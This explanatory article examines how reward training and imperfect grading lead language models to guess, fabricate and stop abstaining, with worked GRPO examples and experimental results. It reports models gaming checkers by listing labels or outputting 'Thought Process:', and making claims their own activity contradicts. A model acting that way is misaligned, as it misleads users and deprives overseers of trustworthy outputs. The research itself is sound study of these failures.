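# How reward for task success and fallible human grading teach language models to fabricate

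## What the training stages do, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model writes text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Such models answer many factual questions correctly, but they also make things up in the same assured tone. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three popular systems on 11 November 2025 what PGGB stands for. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a closed-end fund trading on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said that it did not know or asked where the letters came from.

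Each of these answers is a hallucination, a plausible but false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. Each is also a fabrication, which is a hallucination that supplies invented specifics, such as a quotation, a citation, a date or an account of some action. A model that repeats a popular misconception from its training text hallucinates without fabricating anything. The better response to the PGGB question was abstention, which means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", for lack of knowledge. Declining to help with a harmful request is a separate behaviour, although many papers call both refusals.

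Developers want models to abstain when they do not know the answer, but parts of the training process discourage this. Automatic right-or-wrong scoring gives a guess at least as much credit as an abstention, and human graders reward fabrications they fail to notice. Models already fabricate when these pressures begin, because of earlier stages of training.

### From text prediction to reward

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to each token (a word or word fragment) that actually comes next. The models studied in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) were pretrained on 850 billion tokens. Nearly all of a model's factual knowledge comes from this stage. The resulting base model continues the text it is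 given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as a web page would.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model trains on prompts paired with responses written by people or other models, and learns to imitate those responses. The data sets are tiny by comparison. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, used one with 3,468 conversations. This stage teaches the model to respond to a question with an answer, and how long, detailed and confident that answer should be.

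In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model (now called the policy) writes its own outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses an automatic check instead, such as an answer key or unit tests for code. Both methods give the policy a score but no example answer to copy, so training does not correct an error that leaves the score unchanged.

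### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the confidence it states or implies matches how often its answers are correct.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. Model A gives 50 of its answers 90% confidence, and 45 of those are correct. It gives the other 50 answers 30% confidence, and 15 of those are correct. Model A is calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy at both levels. Model B gives every answer 95% confidence, which is 35 percentage points above its accuracy, so it is overconfident. If a user discards every answer below 50% confidence, 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones remain from model A, while all 60 right answers and all 40 wrong ones remain from model B.

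A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence has zero calibration error.

### Why fabrication comes before any reward

A base model completing the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" will produce a date, because that is what follows such words in ordinary text. If his birthday never appeared in the training data, no pattern in the rest of the data reveals it, so the model spreads its probability across the days of the year and produces a date that looks like a real birthday. This can happen even if the training text contains no falsehoods.

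Kalai and colleagues make the argument precise by comparing writing with sorting. They use the probability a model gives each statement to sort a set in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. They prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, minus some corrections. For a birthday that was absent from training, the model can sort no better than chance, so it must also make errors when it writes.

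For arbitrary facts of this sort they derive a lower bound from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With N training examples and 364 possible wrong answers to each question, the bound (which holds with at least 99% probability) is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate appears because of an estimator from Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose the training data hold 100 million birthday statements, and 20% of them concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then about 20% of the birthdays in new text will belong to people whose birthdays the training data never gave. A model that keeps supplying dates at the usual rate has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing each of these correctly, so it gets 0.20 × 364/365,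 or just under 20%, of all birthdays wrong. The guaranteed minimum error rate is slightly lower, at roughly 18%, because the second term subtracts half a percentage point and the third about one and a half. With only a million statements, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%.

Training cannot depend on an answer that was never in the data, so the proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. The supplement also describes a simple procedure that memorises every fact in the training data and guesses uniformly on the rest. Its error rate is almost equal to the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly tight.

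The remaining term, δ, measures miscalibration, though in a different sense from the example of models A and B. It compares the probability that the model places on its own high-probability responses with how often those responses occur in real text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is not zero, rescaling those probabilities would improve the model's predictions. A model that answered every prompt with "I don't know" would make no errors but have a large δ. The theorem therefore implies that a model that imitates text well will normally hallucinate, though hallucination is not inevitable. Adding abstentions to the training text does not remove the problem, because the model reproduces them about as often as they occur and gives answers the rest of the time.

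This explanation is consistent with how seldom models err on capital cities, which appear very often in training text. It accounts less well for invented references to books and articles. Publications are mentioned in many places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have been notorious for fabricating them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from how poorly a neural network represents such material, a separate cause that their framework also covers.

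Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the bound by controlling how often facts recur. In very simple word-pair models trained on film data, hallucination rose from about 0 to 50% as the share of once-seen facts went from 0 to 100%. It reached only half because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose. They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, and hallucination fell by up to 40%. Both results agree with the direction of the theorem, which allows a model to hallucinate less if it is miscalibrated.

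### Schulman's imitation account

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up. According to The Decoder's report of the talk, he described the base model as holding a store of facts, which fine-tuning teaches it to use. If the fine-tuning data pair a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi", a model that already has this fact learns to output facts it has stored. If they pair a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo", a model without that fact learns to produce a title when it has none stored, even though the answer in the data is correct. The people who write the examples cannot easily prevent this, since they do not know which facts the model holds.

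The first careful test came a year later, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The researchers put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S base model 170 times, under varied prompts, and labelled a fact unknown if the right answer never came up. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and its accuracy on other questions dropped only after it had learned them. After full training on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered 55.8% of the questions it had answered most reliably before, compared with 95.6% when training was stopped early.

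The researchers also replaced the training answers the model didn't know with "I don't know". With early stopping, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of them. Out of every hundred questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22, and right answers from 43 to about 36.

These results measured damage to facts the model already had, which is not quite what Schulman described, although they looked like confirmation of his account. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage and looked for its cause. They taught models invented facts about places, some with city-like names such as "Bergadena" and others with random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the damage came from a general habit of answering without knowledge, it should have been equal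 in both cases. After a million facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the city-like names and by between 0 and 4 points with the random identifiers. At ten thousand facts, names that only partly resembled those of cities caused an intermediate drop. The new facts seem to overwrite existing facts about similarly named places. In the main experiment, a penalty that kept the model's outputs close to those of an earlier snapshot reduced the accuracy loss from about 15 points to 2.

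That is strong evidence against the imitation account as an explanation of forgetting. It does not address Schulman's original claim, which was about questions the model could never answer, because Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right.

Becker and colleagues address that worry more directly. They split the training responses into single claims and tested whether the base model (Qwen 3 4B) could recall each one. They then built three training sets, each with the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 abstentions, varying only the mix of recallable and unrecallable claims inside the answers. Finally, they asked the three resulting models for biographies of 500 people.

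| Recallable claims in training answers | Abstentions, of 500 | Share of claims supported | Supported claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models were trained on 302 examples of abstaining, but only the one whose other answers stayed within its knowledge abstained often, as Schulman's account predicts. The experiment covers one small model and one data set, and the answers in the bottom row also contained fewer claims, so it should carry moderate weight. Kang and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions in the way their unfamiliar training examples did. The last column shows that the cautious model gave its users far fewer true statements.

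### Having a fact, noticing its absence, and saying so

A model can answer a factual question incorrectly because it lacks the fact, because it has no internal signal that the fact is missing, or because it has that signal and answers anyway. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

Whether a model can produce a fact depends on how it is asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. (A model may say where Oasis played their first gig yet fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk.) GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without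 step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly. Passing all four questions is a demanding standard, and Wikipedia is about the best-covered source in training data. Still, when a leading model gets a fact wrong, it has often stored that fact, though it may not have been able to recall it when it answered.

The classic study of whether a model can tell what it doesn't know is by Kadavath and colleagues, who tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. When they proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true, the answers they rated above 50% were correct far more often than their answers overall. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right, using the share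 of correct answers among 30 samples as the target. On trivia, the prediction ranked a question the model could answer above one it couldn't about 86% of the time, where chance gives 50%. On other tasks, without further training, the figure was 93% for arithmetic but only 69% for writing Python functions and 61% for word completion, and the probabilities themselves were often far off. Models trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but flattening their output probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected this on three tests.

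Kadavath and colleagues questioned whether their models had learned to judge their own knowledge or merely the difficulty of a question. They found that a model predicted its own success only slightly better than another model's. The doubt has grown since. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), frontier models' predictions about their own behaviour fit smaller models about as well as themselves. That study is only indirect evidence, because it concerns tendencies such as flattery more than the recall of facts. There is also evidence that models have a dedicated signal for familiarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an observation by Lindsey and colleagues that the circuitry for recognising a familiar name seems to run separately from the circuitry that retrieves facts about it. If so, a name may register as familiar even when the model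 knows little about it.

Newer models are still overconfident. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer, or 90% in another run. All four guessed wrongly so often that they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The test cannot show whether the models misjudged their chances of being right or judged them accurately and answered anyway.

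A model's answers can change even when its knowledge doesn't. With no scoring note in the prompt, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of questions, answered 16.0% correctly and got 20.8% wrong. When told that only correct answers earned credit, it abstained on 1.5% of the same questions, answered 21.8% correctly and got 76.7% wrong.

Training also changes how often a model guesses, and can reduce it. Becker and colleagues ran their biography test on public snapshots of the open model OLMo 3 7B from successive training stages. The model abstained on 9 of the 500 people after supervised fine-tuning, on 200 after a stage that trains directly on preferences between pairs of answers, and on 229 after RLVR. The share of its claims that were accurate rose from 30.7% to 45.7% and then 51.8%. The snapshots differ in training data as well as method, so the gain cannot be attributed to any particular reward.

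## Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches a model to guess

In RLVR, the automatic check usually gives a binary reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including abstention. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p on average, and abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore earns more on average whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a birthday the model does not know. Guessing "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has no chance.

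Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers are likely. If a finite set of candidates includes a correct answer, their chances of being correct add up to at least 1, so at least one candidate has a chance above zero. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

### The confidence threshold

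Now let a wrong answer cost L points. Answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, while abstaining still earns 0. Answering is worth it only if

p − L(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. Answering scores better than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above this threshold. With a binary reward, L = 0 and the threshold is zero.

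| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Confidence threshold | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A developer can get the same thresholds without negative scores by adding the penalty L to every score and dividing by 1 + L. A correct answer then still scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores L/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues gave 75% credit for abstaining in their test of four frontier models, which is equivalent to a penalty of 3.

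The p in this formula is the true chance of being correct, as He, He and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026). A model that misjudges this chance during a test will abstain on the wrong questions. During training, however, the rewards depend on how often the model's sampled answers are right, so the model can drift towards guessing without estimating p or working out that a guess is worthwhile.

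Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested whether training follows the threshold. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that solved about 70% of grade-school maths problems when it answered. The formula predicts that this model should stop answering once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. It kept answering at a penalty of roughly 3, but at roughly 9 it ended up saying "I don't know" to almost everything. A higher penalty did make the model stop answering, as the formula predicts, but the penalty needed was somewhat higher than predicted. They explain this by the model's accuracy rising during training, which raised the penalty it could face before "I don't know" became the better response. They checked this explanation with a control in a logic task but not in maths.

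### How the reward reaches the weights

Many RLVR systems use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its R1 reasoning models. For each question the policy writes a group of responses (16 in DeepSeek's case), and a program scores them. GRPO then converts each score into an advantage:

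advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Training makes the tokens in a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Whether a response is reinforced therefore depends on how its reward compares with the rewards for the model's other attempts at the same question.

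If a group of eight responses has two correct answers, five wrong answers and one abstention, a binary reward gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the other six responses. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

- Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73.
- Each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.
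- The abstention also has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

The update pushes the abstention down exactly as hard as each wrong answer. One might conclude that training discourages guessing and abstaining equally, but the seven attempts at an answer include the two correct ones. Added together, the attempts receive 2 × 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about +0.58, while the abstention receives −0.58. Probability therefore moves from abstaining to answering. Bottman and Oblomkov show that this is general. When a group contains both a response with a fixed payoff and attempts with an uncertain one, the expected push goes to whichever pays more on average. Under a binary reward the fixed payoff for abstaining is zero, so any chance of success tips the balance towards attempting an answer. (Their derivation leaves out the division by the standard deviation. This division can shift the threshold when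 errors carry a penalty, but under a binary reward it only rescales the advantages.)

The advantages depend on how many of the eight answers are correct. The last column gives the overall strength of the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that this strength equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

| Correct answers, of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer or abstention | Strength of the update |
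|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

In the row with seven correct answers, abstaining gets a heavy penalty, which is reasonable because the model usually gets that question right. The row with one correct answer is more troubling, because the lucky guess gets the largest advantage in the table, while an abstention, which was probably the better response, gets a negative one.

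### Questions the model never gets right

When no response in the group is correct, all eight rewards are 0, so their mean and every advantage are also 0. The reward then produces no gradient, so it gives no direction for adjusting the weights. It neither discourages a model from inventing eight different birthdays nor encourages it to abstain. DeepSeek's version of the algorithm also includes a term that keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself, but that term does not depend on whether an answer is true.

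Such groups are common on hard questions. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G attempts contains both right and wrong answers as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For eight guesses at an unknown birthday, with p = 1/365, this is about 2.2%. Roughly 98 groups in 100 therefore give the model nothing to learn from, and in the other two a correct guess has an advantage of +2.65. An abstention never scores above the group average, whatever the mix of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

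*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with almost no chance of a correct attempt the "dead zone". Standard GRPO found a correct answer within 16 attempts for only about 35% of the paper's hard set of reasoning problems. Some training recipes drop the uninformative groups. The recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps a group only if it has at least one correct and one incorrect response. This makes the comparisons within each group meaningful, but it also removes the questions on which the model most needs to learn to abstain.

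A model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one question can change how it answers others. If each question had its own weights, a model that abstained on impossible questions before RLVR would keep abstaining on them, because the reward neither encourages nor discourages guessing there. Bottman and Oblomkov measured how training on some problems affects others in their logic task, where a model had to say whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. Before reinforcement learning, an update on problems where the statement did follow shifted the model's verdict on the other problems about as much as an update on those other problems did. They measured a choice between two verdicts, so the result is only suggestive about abstention. If a tendency to answer spreads in a similar way, a model that gains reward by guessing on moderately hard questions will also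 guess on impossible ones.

### Problem sets, final-answer checks and answer formats

The usual training problems make this worse because all of them have answers. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained models on DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems drawn largely from mathematics competitions. "I don't know" is never the correct response to such problems, so a policy that always answers scores at least as well as one that abstains only when its answer would be wrong.

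They also show what such a policy can do with a defective problem. In the original, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. Shi and colleagues removed the information that the numbers start from 1, which makes many answers possible. A model with standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers on the board, which the problem does not state, then did the algebra correctly and answered 37. A model whose training had included some unanswerable problems noticed that the information was insufficient and said that it did not know.

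Checking only the final answer also leaves room for invention in the reasoning. Guo and colleagues based their reward for reasoning problems on the final answer and placed no constraint on the reasoning before it. A solution that relies on a non-existent theorem but reaches the right number earns the same reward of 1 as a sound solution. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that this kind of reward still favours correct reasoning. This is plausible to the extent that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. But the reward does not discourage inventions that leave the answer unchanged, such as a false claim to have checked the result by another method.

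*Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), describes a case in which models had to find a general logical rule that explained some examples, but the checker tested only whether the response gave each example the right label. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. An obvious remedy is to have a second model read the reasoning, but DeepSeek decided against this for its reasoning tasks because it had found that policies learn to exploit learned graders during long training runs.

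Finally, answer formats encourage models to give an answer even when they don't know it. The template for R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first version, describes a conversation in which the user asks a question and the assistant "solves it", and it requires an answer between special tags. For maths, a program looks for the final answer in a set place, such as a box, and compares it with the answer key. A model could write "I don't know" in the box or ask for the missing information, but neither would match the key.

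Changing the format to allow "I don't know" would not be enough, however. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a small model on logic puzzles with a prompt that explicitly allowed that answer. In the run with no penalty for errors, the model almost never gave it, although it got around 15% of the puzzles wrong.

### Guessing and knowing fabrication

This argument applies only to answers that might be right. It does not extend to knowing fabrication, in which the model's reasoning, other answers or internal activity indicate that it has the information to tell that the content is false. When an answer is certain to be false, p is zero and an accurate checker gives it no reward, the same as an abstention. A binary reward therefore gives the model no reason to prefer the fabrication. A model that has the correct answer does best by giving it, and a model that doesn't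 does better on average with a guess that could be true than with a statement it has the information to reject.

An accurate right-or-wrong reward therefore explains why a model guesses, but does not by itself explain why it would knowingly fabricate. The reward could still contribute indirectly, since a model that has learned to always give an answer might do so even when it has reason to think the answer is wrong. A direct incentive to knowingly fabricate requires a grader that sometimes rewards false content.

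Bottman and Oblomkov compare the two kinds of reward in their main experiment. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model the logic task described above. To say that a statement did not follow, the model had to list everything that did follow, and a program checked the list. If the model said that the statement did follow, it got a smaller, guaranteed reward even without a proof. Before reinforcement learning, about 77% of the model's lists were valid. When the guaranteed reward was well above the average reward for a list, the model learned to say that statements followed even when they did not.

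The model still contained the information needed to tell true from false. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the model's internal activity. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into false claims. Given one statement that followed and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time. By contrast, models rewarded on the same task only for verdicts with a valid proof or list continued to recognise at least 90% of the statements that did not follow.

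This is good evidence that unverified rewards can teach a model to make claims that its own internal activity contradicts. It is more limited as evidence about knowing fabrication in chatbots, because the models were small, the task was artificial, and the falsehood was a one-word verdict rather than an invented quotation or source. The internal signal had also shifted in the collapsed models, so the probe, with its original cut-off, classified most of their false statements as true, although it still ranked them below the true ones. A researcher can extract the distinction between true and false statements from the model's activity, but this does not show that the model uses it when it answers.

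The checker may not be accurate. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers. Checkers that apply fixed rules to maths answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. On MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, one such checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers. In another study in the survey, a language-model judge approved the opening words of a solution even when no solution followed. About 94% of the outputs from the policy trained against it became the phrase "Thought Process:". An automatic grader can therefore create the same kind of incentive as an inattentive human grader.

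### Whether greater accuracy would solve the problem

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers cannot eliminate hallucination just by making models more accurate, because some questions will remain unanswerable however capable models become. Their examples are unlisted birthdays and impossible questions, and OpenAI adds questions too ambiguous to answer without clarification.

On a set of 1,000 questions, 50 of which lack a premise like the blackboard problem, two models might answer the other 950 perfectly. One abstains on the 50 and the other invents an answer to each. If the answer key has no entry for "this cannot be determined", both models score 950, and users can't tell from the score that one of them fabricated 50 answers. The proof that abstaining is always worse does not apply here, because it assumes that a correct answer exists. Since both responses earn the same reward, the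 model keeps whatever habit it learned elsewhere, and on the 950 answerable questions it learned to answer. For a question about an unlisted birthday, the reward slightly favors fabrication, because there is a true date and a guess could match it.

Greater accuracy does help. A model that knows more, or can search the web, needs to guess less often, and OpenAI notes that some models already score close to 100% on simple tests. But recognising what it does not know is a separate skill. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can safely say so, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

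## What experiments show about reinforcement learning and abstention

If binary rewards favour guessing, a model should abstain less after RLVR than before. Most researchers who have tested one model on the same unanswerable questions before and after training found this drop. Other studies report that reinforcement learning made models more accurate on factual questions, and some present this as a fall in hallucination. Many of these other studies did not count abstentions, so their results conflict less with the finding that models abstain less than they seem to.

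### The hallucination tax

Shi and colleagues, who devised the blackboard problem described above, ran the most direct test. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make problems from DeepScaleR unanswerable in one of five ways: deleting a key fact, making one vague, adding a condition that makes no sense, asking about something the problem never mentions, or deleting the question. For instance, a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 became one about subsets of "some positive integers". o3-mini could leave a problem unchanged if every possible edit would have been too obvious. Two of the researchers checked 300 random samples and judged about 87% of o3-mini's versions to be unanswerable, though agreement between the two was only moderate.

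They then trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. Every prompt included an instruction to put "I don't know" in the answer box if the model did not know the answer. The models could therefore always abstain, but they never received any reward for doing so on the standard problems.

Abstention on unanswerable questions fell in all four models. On one set of maths word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%, a relative drop of 73%, and the largest relative drops exceeded 80%. The drops in percentage points were smaller because the models started with average abstention rates of 20% or less across the test sets.

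The researchers replaced 10% of the problems with spoiled ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward, and repeated the training. Each cell in the table shows the figure for standard training first, then the figure for training with the spoiled problems.

| Model | Abstention on unanswerable word problems | Abstention on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on grade-school maths | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
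|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

For the three larger models, a small change to the data more than reversed the drop in abstention. The smallest model's abstention rate barely changed until spoiled problems made up 30% of its training set, when it rose to about 90%. Accuracy fell most on the AMC competition, which has only 40 problems. On the other benchmarks, it usually fell by five points or less. Spoiling more of the training problems reduced accuracy further. With half of them spoiled, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems dropped from about 55% to 45%.

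The results in the column on factual questions are the most surprising, since the models were trained only on mathematics. Shi and colleagues take them as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, but there may be a simpler explanation. All their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything other than a well-formed maths problem would also have scored close to 100% on the factual set. A test that included answerable factual questions would have distinguished between the two explanations.

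The experiment added the spoiled problems and the reward for abstaining on them at the same time, so it is also unclear which produced the effect. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) fine-tuned search agents (models that look things up before answering) on examples that included abstentions, without any reward. When abstentions made up 10%, 20% and 30% of the examples, the agents abstained on 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of questions. Tripling the share left the abstention rate almost unchanged, while accuracy fell from 52.5% to 50.5%. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but examples alone do not seem to be enough.

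### AbstentionBench

Spoiled maths problems are only one kind of question that a model should not answer directly. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which they sorted into six kinds:

- The answer is unknown to anyone, as with an unsolved problem.
- The question has a false premise ("Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?").
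- The answer may have changed since the model's training data ended.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary detail. A dog's dose of a drug prescribed per kilogram depends on the dog's weight, for example.
- The user's meaning is unclear.

Their definition of abstention includes asking for the missing detail, correcting the premise, or answering with clear caveats, as well as a boxed "I don't know". A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response qualified and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

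No model did well on every dataset, and size hardly mattered. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average recall. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on maths and science questions.

That figure is weak evidence about reinforcement learning. It comes from two models, s1.1 32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which Kirichenko and colleagues compared with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Developers made both by supervised fine-tuning of those chat models on written-out reasoning. That step used no reinforcement learning, so rewards cannot be the direct cause of the lower recall. The two models may have learned to answer when they should abstain from the reasoning they were trained to imitate.

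Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. In both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, supervised fine-tuning and then preference training raised recall on most kinds of question, but recall dropped sharply on questions that lacked context. RLVR, the last stage, lowered recall. Because each copy starts from the previous one, the comparison isolates the effect of the RLVR stage, but not that of the reward, since the stage also introduced a new set of maths and instruction-following problems.

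In the biography test by Becker and colleagues, however, OLMo 3 7B abstained more often after RLVR than before it. The questions in that test were about real people the model might not know, whereas most AbstentionBench questions have something wrong in them. The two models were also trained with different recipes. Either difference could explain the opposite results.

### What a prompt can repair

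Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that described when a model should abstain. It raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without making them abstain much more often on answerable questions. They still doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty. But if a prompt can recover lost abstentions, at least some of the original failures came from a tendency to answer anyway rather than from that inability.

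Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows a limit of this kind of repair. Moon tested twelve training checkpoints from four small open models on trivia questions, telling them that an abstention would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer. On average, they abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding a one-line instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, however, increasing the credit for abstaining from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

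One of them, the finished version of OLMo 3 7B, abstained on 483 of 500 questions at the lowest threshold. When forced to answer those 483, it got 32% right, so the extra line deprived its users of more than 150 correct answers. Still, the few answers that the twelve checkpoints gave were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 35–61% when they had to answer everything. A prompt can make a small model cautious, and the model can to some extent select the answers more likely to be right, but the user can't control how cautious it is through the prompt.

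### Less knowledge or less caution

A model's error rate can rise because it knows less or because it abstains less. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these causes, because wrong answers and abstentions both count as not correct. Researchers need the shares of questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered.

OpenAI's widely quoted results on PersonQA, its own set of questions about people, are a good example. OpenAI published scores in April 2025 in the system card (a safety report) for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, and later tested its open models, gpt-oss, on the same questions. OpenAI reports the shares of right and wrong answers, and the last two columns are calculated from these.

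| Model and date of the report | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (April 2025) | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |
| o4-mini (August 2025) | 36% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 30% | 49% | 21% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | 16% | 53% | 31% | 23% |

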